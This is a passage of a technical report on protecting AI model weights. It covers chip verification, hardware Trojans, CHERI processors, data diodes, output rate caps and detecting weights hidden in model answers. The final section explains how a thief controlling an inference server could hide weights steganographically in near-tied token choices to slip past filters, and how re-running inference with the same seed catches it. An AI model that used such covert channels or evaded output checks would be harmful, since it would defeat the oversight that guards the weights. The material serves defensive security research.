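At the estimated repeat rate of 1,250 lines per person-year, proving a component of 20,000 lines would take 16 person-years, and a design of a million lines would take 800. These figures are only rough guides for hardware, because solvers can do more of the work on a circuit, which has a fixed number of registers, but every added bit doubles the number of possible states. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) puts verification at 60 to 70 percent of a chip's development cost and schedule. Most of that effort goes into showing that the chip works, whereas secrecy requires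 showing that it does nothing else.

Accelerators repeat the same computing unit more than a hundred times, which makes verification easier because one proof can cover every copy. A proof about secrecy can also skip most of the arithmetic. Multipliers are hard for solvers to analyze, but engineers can ignore how each one works, assume its output may depend on any of its inputs, and prove only where that output can go.

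Published work on verifying accelerators is still at an early stage. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) applied AI tools to NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, but its case study covered only the module that receives configuration requests. That module is a sensible place to start because a check there can stop an unauthorized request before it takes effect, but it is a very small part of an accelerator.

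### Proofs written with AI

A June 2026 RAND study examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The answer depends in large part on how much AI can reduce the effort that proofs require, and RAND has also funded a test of that.

In the test, *High Voltage*, the verification company Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. will try to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up connections for WireGuard, a widely used program for private networks. This would take about two person-years at the rate of seL4's original proof, but the partners aim to finish in days or weeks. Galois will use an established set of proof tools, and Math, Inc. will use a newer one. If they fail, they will document where the tools fell short, which would also help a funder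 planning hardware proofs.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes much further, concluding that verification at AI speed is practical and even essential to productivity. It describes research and engineering by a fleet of AI systems whose mathematical claims all had to pass a machine check. Expert teams needed years to build earlier verified systems such as seL4. The account is self-reported, but the proofs require little trust because a small program checks each one, regardless of who or what wrote it. That program can't check whether the specification describes the right behavior. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people who can write and review specifications will become the scarce resource.

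### Comparing the chip with its design

Someone at the factory, or at a company that prepares designs for it, could add a circuit that no proof covered. Engineers call this a hardware Trojan. It might stay inactive until it receives one particular 64-bit value, then copy protected memory to an output. Testers would be very unlikely to find it, since trying every 64-bit value at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

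A Trojan can also be about as small as a single logic gate. Researchers at the University of Michigan built one into a processor in 2016. Its capacitor gained a little charge each time a chosen wire switched, and once the capacitor was full, the Trojan gave the attacker's program full control of the processor.

The most direct way to look for a Trojan is to take the chip apart. Technicians grind and etch it down to the relevant layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the design files. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, tried this on four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations. They altered the design files in 40 places to create mismatches, and their software found 37. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the standard blocks from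 which designers build logic.

Current accelerators are much larger and have much finer features. Their closest wires repeat roughly every 25 nanometres, compared with about 90 in the 28-nanometre generation. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same and each cell had ten transistors, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would produce about 11 million false alarms, although large, regular memory arrays might reduce that number. A root of trust with half a million cells would produce about 170, which a small team could investigate.

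In 2024, researchers in Switzerland used X-rays to image part of a commercial chip at a resolution of about 4 nanometres, fine enough to show the wiring in current chips. But their sample was only a few micrometres across, and an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die would yield tens of millions of such samples.

Some Trojans don't change the wiring. In 2013, researchers showed how to weaken a random-number generator by altering only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The chip would look normal in ordinary pictures. Another team later showed that an electron microscope could reveal the change, but inspectors have to know to look for it.

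Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check samples. Sampling works well if the attacker changed the masks from which the factory prints every chip, because any sample would contain the Trojan. But if an attacker slipped 100 altered chips into an order of 100,000, inspecting 100 chosen at random would catch at least one only about 10 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance would require destroying about 3,000 chips, worth $105 million at an assumed $35,000 each.

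Inspectors can compare the surviving chips with samples that passed. They can measure power use while each chip runs the same program, or photograph the circuits through the back of the chip with infrared light, which passes through silicon. Both methods can find large additions. But normal variation in power use can hide a Trojan of a few gates, and infrared pictures are far too blurred to show one. Any comparison with the design also requires the vendor to share its layout files, which are among its most valuable secrets.

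### Making sure the inspected chip is the one installed

Once a chip has passed its checks, the buyer can record the public key of its root of trust. When the chip arrives in the rack, it signs a fresh challenge, and the buyer checks the signature against the recorded key. A valid signature shows that the right key is present, but not that the rest of the chip is unaltered. If the factory added a Trojan before loading the keys, every altered chip would pass this check.

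Two open-source designs let outsiders examine the part that does the signing. Google and the nonprofit lowRISC launched OpenTitan in 2019, mainly as a separate security chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton began producing it in 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that vendors can build into processors and accelerators, and version 1.0 followed in 2024. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests extending either design into a processor that monitors an accelerator.

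A security block inside the accelerator, such as Caliptra, is better suited to protecting weights than a separate security chip, because an attacker could unsolder the accelerator from its board and leave the separate chip to attest to a replacement. A vendor's support for Caliptra doesn't mean that a particular product contains it, so buyers should ask which version an accelerator uses and what the vendor changed. Anyone can repeat a proof about Caliptra's open-source design, but the factory's cell designs and production steps remain private.

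Physical custody has to protect chips from any tampering that the key cannot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes specialized seals and cameras to make accelerators already in use tamper-evident, and a laboratory could use the same methods on chips from inspection to installation. Spare parts need particular care because they arrive in small batches long after the first delivery. A laboratory could buy several years' spares with the original order, so that an attacker doesn't know which chips will become replacements.

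### Running the work on several untrusted chips

A buyer who can't trust any single chip can run the same calculation on chips from different suppliers and compare the results. This method, called recomputation, was among those discussed at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on checking claims about AI development. Much of the interest comes from arms control. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system that rival states could add to existing hardware to check each other's computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment first.

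Those states mainly want to know what a computer did, and redundancy is very good at catching wrong results because one uncompromised chip is enough to expose an error. It is much worse at keeping the weights secret, since any compromised chip can leak them by itself.

Suppose each supplier's chip has a 10 percent chance of containing a Trojan, independently of the others. With three chips, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1 percent, so a shared wrong answer could go unnoticed at most that often. But the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 percent, and that chip holds the weights. Adding suppliers therefore makes errors easier to catch but increases the risk of theft. A Trojan built for theft can also return correct results, so comparing the chips' outputs would not reveal it.

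Cryptographic proofs of computation also leave the weights exposed, because the machine needs them to produce the proof and a Trojan could steal them. The machine produces the proof along with its answer, and a verifier can check the proof without trusting the machine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead for inference, a light form of fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven open problems to solve before the method is practical.

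One form of redundancy does protect secrets. A trusted device can split a weight matrix W into a random matrix R and the remainder W − R, then have a different chip multiply each part by the input. The device adds the results to get the correct answer. If it uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, neither part alone reveals anything about W. Splitting the matrix doubles the multiplications and sends every layer's results through the trusted device, which would be a severe bottleneck for a large model. Two chips with the same Trojan could also combine their parts to recover W.

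A more practical way to protect secrecy with inspectable parts is to surround the accelerators with them. The device that controls outgoing data doesn't need to be as fast as an accelerator, so designers can build it in an older, coarser manufacturing process where imaging works. A Trojan in an accelerator could still read the weights but would have to get them past that device. This approach suits a sealed facility with little outgoing traffic much better than a public service, where a Trojan could hide stolen weights in millions of answers.

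### What engineers could verify by 2029

A chip in service in 2029 needs a finished design by about 2027 or 2028, which leaves little time for proofs. The estimates in this table are judgements based on the size of each part and the evidence above.

| Part of the accelerator | Proof of the design by 2029 | Check of the manufactured part by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Likely, especially from an open design | Likely on samples of a separate chip in an older process; uncertain inside an accelerator |
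| Firewall between the host and protected memory | Likely if the vendor keeps its rules simple | Uncertain |
| Memory and link encryption | Likely, because one proof covers identical engines | Unlikely for every copy |
| Command processor and firmware | Possible for a reduced set of commands | Unlikely |
| Arithmetic units | Largely unnecessary for secrecy | Unlikely; recomputation can catch errors |
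| Caches, schedulers and internal network | Unlikely in full | Unlikely |
| HBM | Unnecessary for secrecy if the accelerator encrypts its contents | Unlikely |
| Whole accelerator | Unlikely unless AI sharply reduces the cost | Very unlikely |

With AI, design proofs could take less work than estimated. If AI reduced the labor a hundredfold, a proof for a million lines would take 8 person-years instead of 800. AI would help much less with inspecting manufactured chips, where the obstacles are the size of the chip, the resolution of the microscope and the need to destroy each sample.

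Funders could start with public specifications that several vendors could use for the root of trust, firewall and encryption engines. Proofs about a commercial chip need the vendor's cooperation, and a vendor is more likely to cooperate on a few small blocks than on its whole design.

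## CHERI processors for the host machines

Even if a host processor matches its design exactly, attackers can steal the weights by exploiting mistakes in the software it runs. Many of the most dangerous mistakes are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design that stops many of these errors in hardware, and existing programs usually need only small changes to use it.

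### Errors inside the protected area

On Nvidia's current products, the host's protected area handles unencrypted weights. Confidential computing doesn't fix bugs in the software inside that area. This software usually includes a whole operating system and the accelerator's driver, and it must process outside data such as network messages. An attacker who sends data that triggers a memory error may be able to take over the protected area. Attestation at start-up would not reveal this, because the machine started with the approved code.

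Attackers can look for such an error in a great deal of code. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a recent Linux kernel at over 40 million lines. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Linux GPU driver alone has more than three million. It also cites Google's finding that GPU drivers contained four of nine flaws that attackers used in 2023 to gain higher privileges on Android before a fix existed.

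An accelerator that shuts out its host would reduce the danger but not eliminate it, because an attacker who took control of the host could still try a composition attack.

### Pointers that carry their own limits

An ordinary pointer is a 64-bit number that gives a location in memory. The processor can't tell which object the programmer meant, so it allows access to any address open to the whole program. CHERI replaces the number with a capability, which has four parts:

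- The address takes up 64 bits, as before.
- The bounds state where the accessible memory begins and ends, in compressed form.
- The permissions state whether the program may read, write or execute what is there.
- The validity tag is one extra bit, which the hardware keeps where ordinary instructions can't reach it.

When the machine starts, the operating system holds capabilities for all of memory. It derives a smaller one for each program, and the program's memory allocator derives a still smaller one for each object. On every access, the processor checks the tag, bounds and permissions, and raises an exception if any check fails.

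A program can reduce a capability's rights but never increase them. If the program tries to widen the bounds, or writes ordinary data over part of the capability, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working. An attacker therefore can't make a working pointer out of numbers.

Bounds alone don't prevent use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using a pointer to memory it has already freed. CHERI systems can deal with these by revocation. The system quarantines freed memory, searches for capabilities that still point to it and clears their tags before reusing the memory.

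Developers can also divide software into compartments, each of which starts with only the capabilities it needs. A compartment that reads network messages might have access to an input buffer and an output buffer but not to any key. An attacker who takes it over gets the two buffers and can make any calls to other compartments that it is allowed to make. A sealed capability lets one compartment call another at a fixed entry point without being able to read the other's memory.

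### One out-of-bounds read

Suppose a key server stores an incoming message in a 64-byte buffer at addresses 1000 to 1063, and the next 32 bytes contain an encryption key. The server sends each message back as a connection test, but it doesn't check the length stated in the message. An attacker who sends 64 bytes and claims to have sent 96 receives the key along with the message. The Heartbleed flaw, found in 2014 in the widely used OpenSSL library, worked in much the same way.

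| Step | Ordinary processor | CHERI processor |
|---|---|---|
| The program requests a buffer | It receives the number 1000 | It receives a capability for addresses 1000 to 1063 |
| It copies the first 64 bytes | The copy succeeds | The copy succeeds |
| It reads address 1064 | It gets the first byte of the key | The address is out of bounds, so the processor raises an exception |
| It finishes the request | The attacker receives the message and the key | The program stops before it sends anything |

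The attacker can still crash the server, and under SL5 any keys that existed only in its memory would be permanently lost. Message handling should therefore have its own compartment, so that it can restart without losing the keys. CHERI would not detect the error if the programmer had put the buffer and the key in one object, unless the compiler set separate bounds for each field.

### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

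The best-known estimate comes from the Microsoft Security Response Center's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), which assessed on paper all the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019. *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*, a post on the University of Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives the result as more than 67 percent. It also cites 74 percent for open-source desktop software, from a study by Capabilities Limited, a company that develops CHERI.

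Much of the benefit depends on revocation. MSRC's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) put the share at about 43 percent for bounds checks combined with existing defences, and at almost 70 percent once revocation worked for the heap, the memory that programs request as they run.

Li and colleagues at the University of Utah studied operating-system kernels, which matter more for a host. At least two people classified each of 439 known flaws in Linux and FreeBSD. They judged that CHERI would block 61 percent with revocation and 35 percent without it. The lower figure applies today because the kernel of CheriBSD, the main CHERI operating system, has no revocation. The researchers aren't sure revocation can be made practical in kernels, because kernels allocate and free memory so often.

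Of those 439 flaws, 122 are invalid pointers, resource leaks, panics and hangs, which mostly stop the machine and would be of little use to a thief. Of the other 317, CHERI would block 65 percent with revocation and 30 percent without it. Revocation in the kernel is therefore a better research target than it appears from these studies' headline figures.

None of the studies tested attacks on a running system, and the share of past flaws that CHERI would block isn't the probability that it would stop an attacker. If a kernel had 300 exploitable flaws, blocking 61 percent would leave 117, and a state needs only one that leads to the weights. Compartments could make each remaining flaw less useful, but the percentages don't measure that effect.

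### Porting and proofs

Li and colleagues found from FreeBSD's development history that making every pointer in the kernel a capability took about seven months and 16,850 changed lines. Most device drivers needed only a few changes. The effort looks small partly because developers had been adding CHERI support to FreeBSD since 2013. Some of the port is also incomplete. In 401 places, the kernel used a function that returned a capability for all physical memory, and developers had narrowed that capability to a single page in only 107 of those places.

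*Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) estimates that more than 70 organizations had adapted over 100 million lines of other software to CHERI. The software a frontier laboratory would need, such as Nvidia's Linux driver and libraries, is harder for outsiders to port because much of it is proprietary.

Watson, Clarke and colleagues also report a machine-checked proof that Morello's instruction set preserves CHERI's key security properties whatever code runs. The proof covers only the specification, not the manufactured chip or how the operating system hands out capabilities.

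### Speed on Arm's prototype

Morello is a research chip that Arm built by adding CHERI to its Neoverse N1 server processor. It has four cores running at 2.5 GHz and supports up to 64 GB of memory. CHERI added less than 6 percent to the area of the processor cores and caches.

Watson, Clarke and colleagues, some of them Arm engineers, measured the slowdown with SPECint 2006, a standard set of test programs. They ran the design on reconfigurable hardware so they could correct weaknesses found after the chip went to the factory. The first figure in the table comes from CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*, on the research project's website.

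| Configuration | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, with ordinary CHERI code | 28.0% |
| Code adapted to avoid a branch-prediction weakness | 15.0% |
| Also with a costly exception check corrected | 7.4% |
| Also with larger queues for writing to memory | 5.7% |
| Estimate for an optimized future design | 1.8–3.0% |

The team considers pointer size the main unavoidable source of overhead, so it based the final estimate on running ordinary code with pointers widened to 128 bits. No chip has achieved that figure while running CHERI code. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) also tested Morello and found much larger differences between ordinary and CHERI code than its authors had expected.

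How much CHERI slows a program depends on how many pointers the program uses. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) notes that doubling the size of pointers, as CHERI does, halves the effective cache capacity for pointer-heavy work. Weights contain no pointers, so an AI host could encrypt and copy them with little extra delay. The operating system and the Python programs that manage a training run would slow down more.

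### What a buyer can get in 2026

Nobody sells a CHERI processor that could replace the host in an AI server. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of CHERI in defence, describes the Morello processor as experimental and notes that only a limited number of boards exist. Morello also has only four cores, compared with 88 in a current host processor such as Nvidia's Vera.

| Product | Supplier | State in 2026 | Use in an AI server |
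|---|---|---|---|
| ICENI microcontroller | SCI Semiconductor | Production scaling up | Small control tasks |
| Earl Grey 2 root of trust | OpenTitan partners | In development, with optional CHERI | Checking firmware and holding identity keys |
| CHERI processor designs | Codasip | Available to license | Depends on the chip a licensee builds |
| CHERI-Mocha, a 64-bit design that can run Linux | lowRISC | Simulator or reconfigurable hardware only | Prototype for a management controller |
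| Server processor | None | Apparently none announced | Main host |

SCI expected its first ICENI chips back from the factory in late 2025, according to CHERIoT (2025), the project behind the chips' core design. The company has since raised £5 million to scale up production (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M*, 2026). ICENI is for embedded devices and can't run a server operating system. OpenTitan (2026) is adding the same kind of core to its next root of trust, but customers with certified software can leave CHERI off.

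Codasip sells designs that a chip maker must build into a product. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company also plans to offer complete CHERI chips. CHERI-Mocha is free to use, but lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026) states that its features and verification are unfinished. Funding runs until 2028, and lowRISC is still looking for partners to manufacture CHERI-Mocha.

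Software for a future host is further along. Wind River had already adapted its Helix hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, to Morello. *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026) reports that the company is now doing the same for the open RISC-V instruction set. A laboratory planning for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 still can't assume it will be able to buy a CHERI host by then.

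### Moving the GPU driver

Metzger and colleagues tested a smaller change on Morello. They moved most of the driver for its Arm Mali GPU out of the kernel, so that an attacker who took over the driver would no longer control the whole machine. A separate, trusted component kept control of which memory the GPU could reach. The driver ran as an ordinary isolated process in one version and in a CHERI compartment in the other.

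Moving the driver into an ordinary process slowed GPU computing by 7.9 percent on average, and moving it into a CHERI compartment slowed it by 6 percent. In the worst test, the slowdowns were 48.2 and 36.6 percent. CHERI therefore reduced the slowdown, but most of the benefit of isolation came from moving the driver, which developers could also do on a conventional processor. A funder could commission the same work on an Nvidia driver now. Nvidia's driver is far more complex than one for a mobile GPU, so the Morello figures are only a rough guide to the slowdown it would have.

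Isolation also protects against deliberate sabotage. Metzger and colleagues describe a two-line backdoor that a supplier could hide in a kernel driver to give any program full privileges. CHERI alone would not stop it, because kernel code has legitimate access to the data the backdoor changes.

### CHERI in a GPU

Doubling the size of a GPU's registers to hold CHERI capabilities seemed to require too much storage, because a GPU runs many threads at once and each keeps its working values in its own registers. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid most of that extra storage. GPU threads run in groups, and threads in a group usually work on the same array, so their capabilities have different addresses but the same bounds. The processor can store those bounds once for the whole group.

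This reduced the extra register storage from 103 percent to 14 percent, and Naylor and colleagues forecast 7 percent with a better compiler. Programs ran 1.6 percent slower on average and needed no changes to their source code. The same programs in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, ran 46 percent slower, mostly because software had to check the bounds. CHERI added about 18 percent to the prototype's logic, though Naylor and colleagues expect a lower share in a commercial GPU.

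The prototype was a single 32-bit processing unit running at 180 MHz, without caches. A commercial GPU has more than a hundred such units, and AI accelerators also have matrix units, which the prototype lacked. A useful next step would be a 64-bit version with several processing units, caches and a matrix unit.

Capabilities could also help with verified fused kernels. If a kernel's only writable capability covers its output area, engineers no longer have to prove that every write stays there. The accelerator's firmware would have to issue the capabilities under rules approved by the owner of the weights, because the host could otherwise give the kernel a capability that points to the wrong matrix.

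### Attacks CHERI doesn't stop

CHERI enforces the access rights a programmer grants, even when they are the wrong ones. In the kernel study, it blocked none of the 36 access-control flaws. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out that it also doesn't stop a program from reading memory that the program holds a capability for but hasn't yet filled. That memory may still contain part of a key. Li and colleagues counted 31 such flaws, which an allocator could make less dangerous by wiping memory before reuse.

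*Arm Morello Programme* (Watson, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) states that Morello is not meant to resist side channels, speculative-execution attacks, voltage faults or stray radio signals. Speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts early, is a particular concern for compartments because processors have defences between separate address spaces, but CHERI compartments can share one. Metzger and colleagues propose a small hardware change to prevent speculative-execution attacks between the processes they placed together.

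Physical attackers could also target the validity tags. A fault that changed one tag from 0 to 1 might turn ordinary data into a working capability, and an interposer on the memory wires might do the same if the tags were stored in unprotected memory. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) studies such attacks in an emulator. A CHERI host for SL5 would therefore need memory encryption with integrity codes that cover the tags.

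Devices are another gap, because network cards, disks and accelerators can read and write the host's memory directly, without going through the processor's checks. The usual protection is an IOMMU, a unit that limits each device to certain pages of memory. A page is typically 4,096 bytes, so a device that needs a 64-byte buffer can also reach the other 4,032 bytes on that page. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026) proposes CapChecker, a hardware unit that would check each device's memory accesses against capabilities. Flaws in a device's own firmware could still leak any data the device legitimately handles.

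### Memory tagging and safer languages

Memory tagging is a simpler hardware defence that is already on sale. Arm's version gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 labels and stores the matching label in unused bits of the pointer. An access fails if the labels differ. With random labels, a bad pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so an attacker would have about even odds of success within 11 attempts. The defence is much stronger if the operator shuts down the service after the first failed access.

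Safer languages such as Rust work on any processor. Li and colleagues judged that Rust would have blocked 84 percent of a set of Linux driver flaws, compared with 70 percent for CHERI with revocation and 38 percent for CHERI without it. Rust also catches many timing errors between threads. However, the compiler can't check everything in code marked "unsafe", and one mistake there can expose all of a program's memory.

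| | CHERI | Memory tagging | Safer language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | Blocked exactly, to the object's bounds | Usually detected | Blocked outside unsafe code |
| Existing C code | Recompile, with some changes | Few changes | Rewrite |
| Compartments within a program | Yes | No | Limited |
| Server hardware in 2026 | None | Some Arm processors | Any |

The main argument for CHERI is that there is too much old code to rewrite quickly in a safer language. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include several of CHERI's designers, argue that it may be the fastest route to widespread memory safety. But developers can get much of the benefit of a safer language by using it only for new code. *Secure by Design Principles* (2026) cites Google's report that the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent in six years, after the company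 moved new development to memory-safe languages.

### Which host functions should wait for CHERI

The case for waiting is weakest for small programs that handle keys. A team can write a key server and its attestation checks in a safer language now, and verify the most sensitive parts. Moving accelerator drivers out of the kernel shouldn't wait either, because it helps on current machines.

The main operating system and hypervisor have the most to gain from CHERI, because nobody is likely to rewrite their tens of millions of lines of code. But they need a CHERI server chip, and no one has announced one. A laboratory should plan to run both on conventional processors, remove every feature it doesn't need and use memory tagging where the hardware supports it. Meanwhile, it can test its software on Morello or CHERI-Mocha, so that porting doesn't cause further delay if a server chip appears.

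CHERI could arrive much sooner in the small processors around the host. The root of trust and simple management controllers run compact firmware, and suitable CHERI cores already exist. Buyers could ask for CHERI in the next version of these parts without delaying the rest of the server.

The best target for funding may be the processors that run firmware and handle commands inside accelerators. Nvidia already uses RISC-V cores for this work, and RISC-V International is drafting a common CHERI standard that the CHERIoT developers hope will extend to specialized accelerators. If future accelerators block access from the host, this firmware will become some of the most important software protecting the weights. It is also far smaller than a server operating system, so a vendor could port it within one chip generation.

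## Moving data in and out of an isolated cluster

An isolated cluster still has to take in prompts, training data and new software, and send out results. Attackers can use the routes that carry this data. RAND cites the security company ESET, which identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach disconnected networks over a 15-year period. All 17 were suspected of links to states. One expert told RAND that unintended communication on isolated classified networks happened about 300 times a year. Attackers can also disrupt an important service and wait for hurried engineers to plug in a debugging device. Staff are less likely to bypass the official routes if those routes work well.

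### How a data diode works

An optical data diode has a light source on the sending side, a light detector on the receiving side and a fibre between them. The receiving side has no light source, so an attacker who takes over its software still can't send data back through the diode. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes in its security manual that incoming and outgoing data therefore need separate paths.

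Most network software stops working without replies. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, opens a connection with messages in both directions and resends any data the receiver doesn't acknowledge. Diode systems solve this by placing a proxy, a small server, at each end. The sending proxy acknowledges the data as if it were the destination, then sends it across the diode in numbered blocks. The receiving proxy puts the blocks back in order and opens an ordinary connection to the real destination.

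The receiving proxy can detect a missing block but can't request it again, so the sender has to include redundant data in advance. If a one-terabyte model is sent as a million blocks over a link that loses one block in a million, one block will be missing on average. Sending everything twice reduces the chance that any block is missing to about one in a million, provided the losses are independent. Error-correcting codes can achieve similar reliability with less extra data. Losses often come in bursts when the receiver falls behind, so the sender also has to transmit more slowly than the receiver can reliably write.

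Security protocols also need replies. Attestation requires a challenge and a response, so the key server has to be on the same side of the diode as the accelerators. Software that contacts its vendor to confirm a licence will fail behind a diode, so operators should find such programs before they move the cluster there.

Two data diodes pointing in opposite directions let questions in and answers out. They also let malware inside the cluster receive instructions and send out stolen data. The arrangement is still useful because each direction can have its own filter and speed limit, and a software flaw can't turn the inbound link into an outbound one. RAND's sealed data center combines diodes with formally verified protocols.

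### Filtering data and rebuilding files

A cross-domain solution adds inspection to the link. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, a vendor's description, combines a diode in each direction with a "protocol break", which protects against attacks hidden in packet headers. A typical transfer has five steps:

1. The device ends the sender's connection and discards the packet headers, keeping only the content.
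2. It checks that the content has an approved format, such as plain text or a particular type of image.
3. It looks for forbidden content, such as known malware or secret markings.
4. It builds a new file from the permitted values alone. An image becomes a grid of pixels, for example, which the device saves as a fresh image without any hidden fields or scripts.
5. It sends the new file over a new connection.

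Prompts and answers are well suited to rebuilding because they are simple lists of tokens. The device can check that every token is a whole number within the model's vocabulary and discard everything else. This removes attacks on the software that reads the file, but it does not stop attacks carried by the file's meaning, such as a harmful prompt or an answer that contains stolen weights, because these also consist of valid tokens.

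Code is harder to filter, because a device that removed everything executable would leave nothing useful. Thiergart and colleagues require code in the weight enclaves to be tested and signed, and they prohibit interactive programming there. They also ask developers to record which version of the detector screened each item of incoming data, so that a better detector can recheck old data. If the detector flags too many items for people to examine, they may review only a sample.

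### Current speeds and AI traffic

Vendors commonly advertise speeds of 1 to 10 Gbit/s for commercial diodes and cross-domain products. Buyers should ask for the speed with every filter on, because inspecting and rebuilding files takes longer than forwarding them. At 10 Gbit/s, a one-terabyte model takes 13 minutes to transfer and a petabyte of training data takes about nine days. Both times are acceptable for infrequent transfers.

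Inference traffic also fits within the capacity of these products. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that serving customers from a group of racks needs only single-digit gigabits per second, even when each GPU produces thousands of tokens a second. Traffic between accelerators far exceeds what any of these products can carry. One Rubin rack's 260 terabytes a second is about 208,000 times the capacity of a 10 Gbit/s diode.

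The existing products are too fast for outgoing data. A thief with full use of a 10 Gbit/s outbound diode could take the one-terabyte model in the same 13 minutes. The outbound link therefore needs a device that slows it down.

### How long a theft would take

A model with one trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits. A thief would need about 93 days to send them all at 1 Mbit/s, but only 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s. Sending only a quarter of the weights, reduced to four bits each, would take one-eighth of the time.

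A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes 17 bits to encode. The table shows how many tokens each link could carry and how quickly an attacker who controlled all its traffic could steal the model.

| Outgoing rate | Tokens per second | All weights at 8 bits | A quarter of the weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 kbit/s | 750 | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | 59,000 | 93 days | 12 days |
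| 17 Mbit/s | 1 million | 5.4 days | 16 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 59 million | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 588 million | 13 minutes | 100 seconds |

The lowest rate corresponds to RAND's example of a yearly cap of 5 percent of the weights' size. That rate would support a small team using the model, but not a public service. A service that produces a million tokens a second needs 17 Mbit/s, which is enough to move the whole model out of the cluster in less than a week.

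Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware cap relies on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave the cluster, and they call for other controls where it isn't. They leave the cap's value to each developer, who should set it so that stealing the model would take unacceptably long for the thief.

The cap has to apply to the combined output of all machines. If 10,000 servers each had their own cap of 1 Mbit/s, together they could send 10 Gbit/s. Software inside the enclave must also be unable to change or bypass the cap, since an attacker might control that software.

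A laboratory can reduce the data it needs to send out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's "thinking tokens", the working it writes before an answer, and combining results inside the enclave. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside too. A thousand employees who each read 10 tokens a second would need 170 kbit/s. At that rate, stealing all the weights would take about a year and a half.

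Automated research, the draft's primary use case, needs much more bandwidth. If 100,000 AI agents outside the enclave each received 50 tokens a second, the traffic would reach 85 Mbit/s, and a thief could steal the model in 26 hours at that rate. The draft instead proposes sending out only high-level experiment plans, which less capable models would carry out in the wider SL5 network. That network has no outside connection either, so a thief who got the weights out of the enclave would still have to get them out of the network.

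### Checking answers for hidden weights

When a service needs more capacity than a safe cap allows, the developer has to check what the answers contain. An attacker who controls the server can hide data in ordinary text by choosing between plausible words, a method called steganography. A choice between two equally good words sends one bit. Filters that look for strings of numbers or improbable text can miss this because every sentence reads normally.

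*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting weights hidden in a model's output by checking whether the model would have chosen those words. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one using random numbers determined by a number called the seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. Small rounding differences between computers sometimes change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can therefore hide data only in choices between nearly tied tokens.

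Checking the answer takes less compute than producing it, because the second computer already has the finished text and can process all of its tokens together. This typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating them one by one. The second computer needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to be inside the enclave, and it must run on hardware and software separate from the main service. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the second computer, but Rinberg and colleagues report that current methods take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

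In the researchers' tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, the best result left an attacker with less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, assuming 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day. On the 17 Mbit/s service, the same 200-fold reduction would lengthen a full theft from 5.4 days to three years. Stealing a quarter of the weights at four bits each would still take only four and a half months, so the operator of a frontier service would want a stronger check.

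Handling false alarms also needs more research. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the rate is per token, even the lower figure means 100 false alarms a second at a million tokens a second. An operator can't investigate each one, so has to look for a pattern across many answers.

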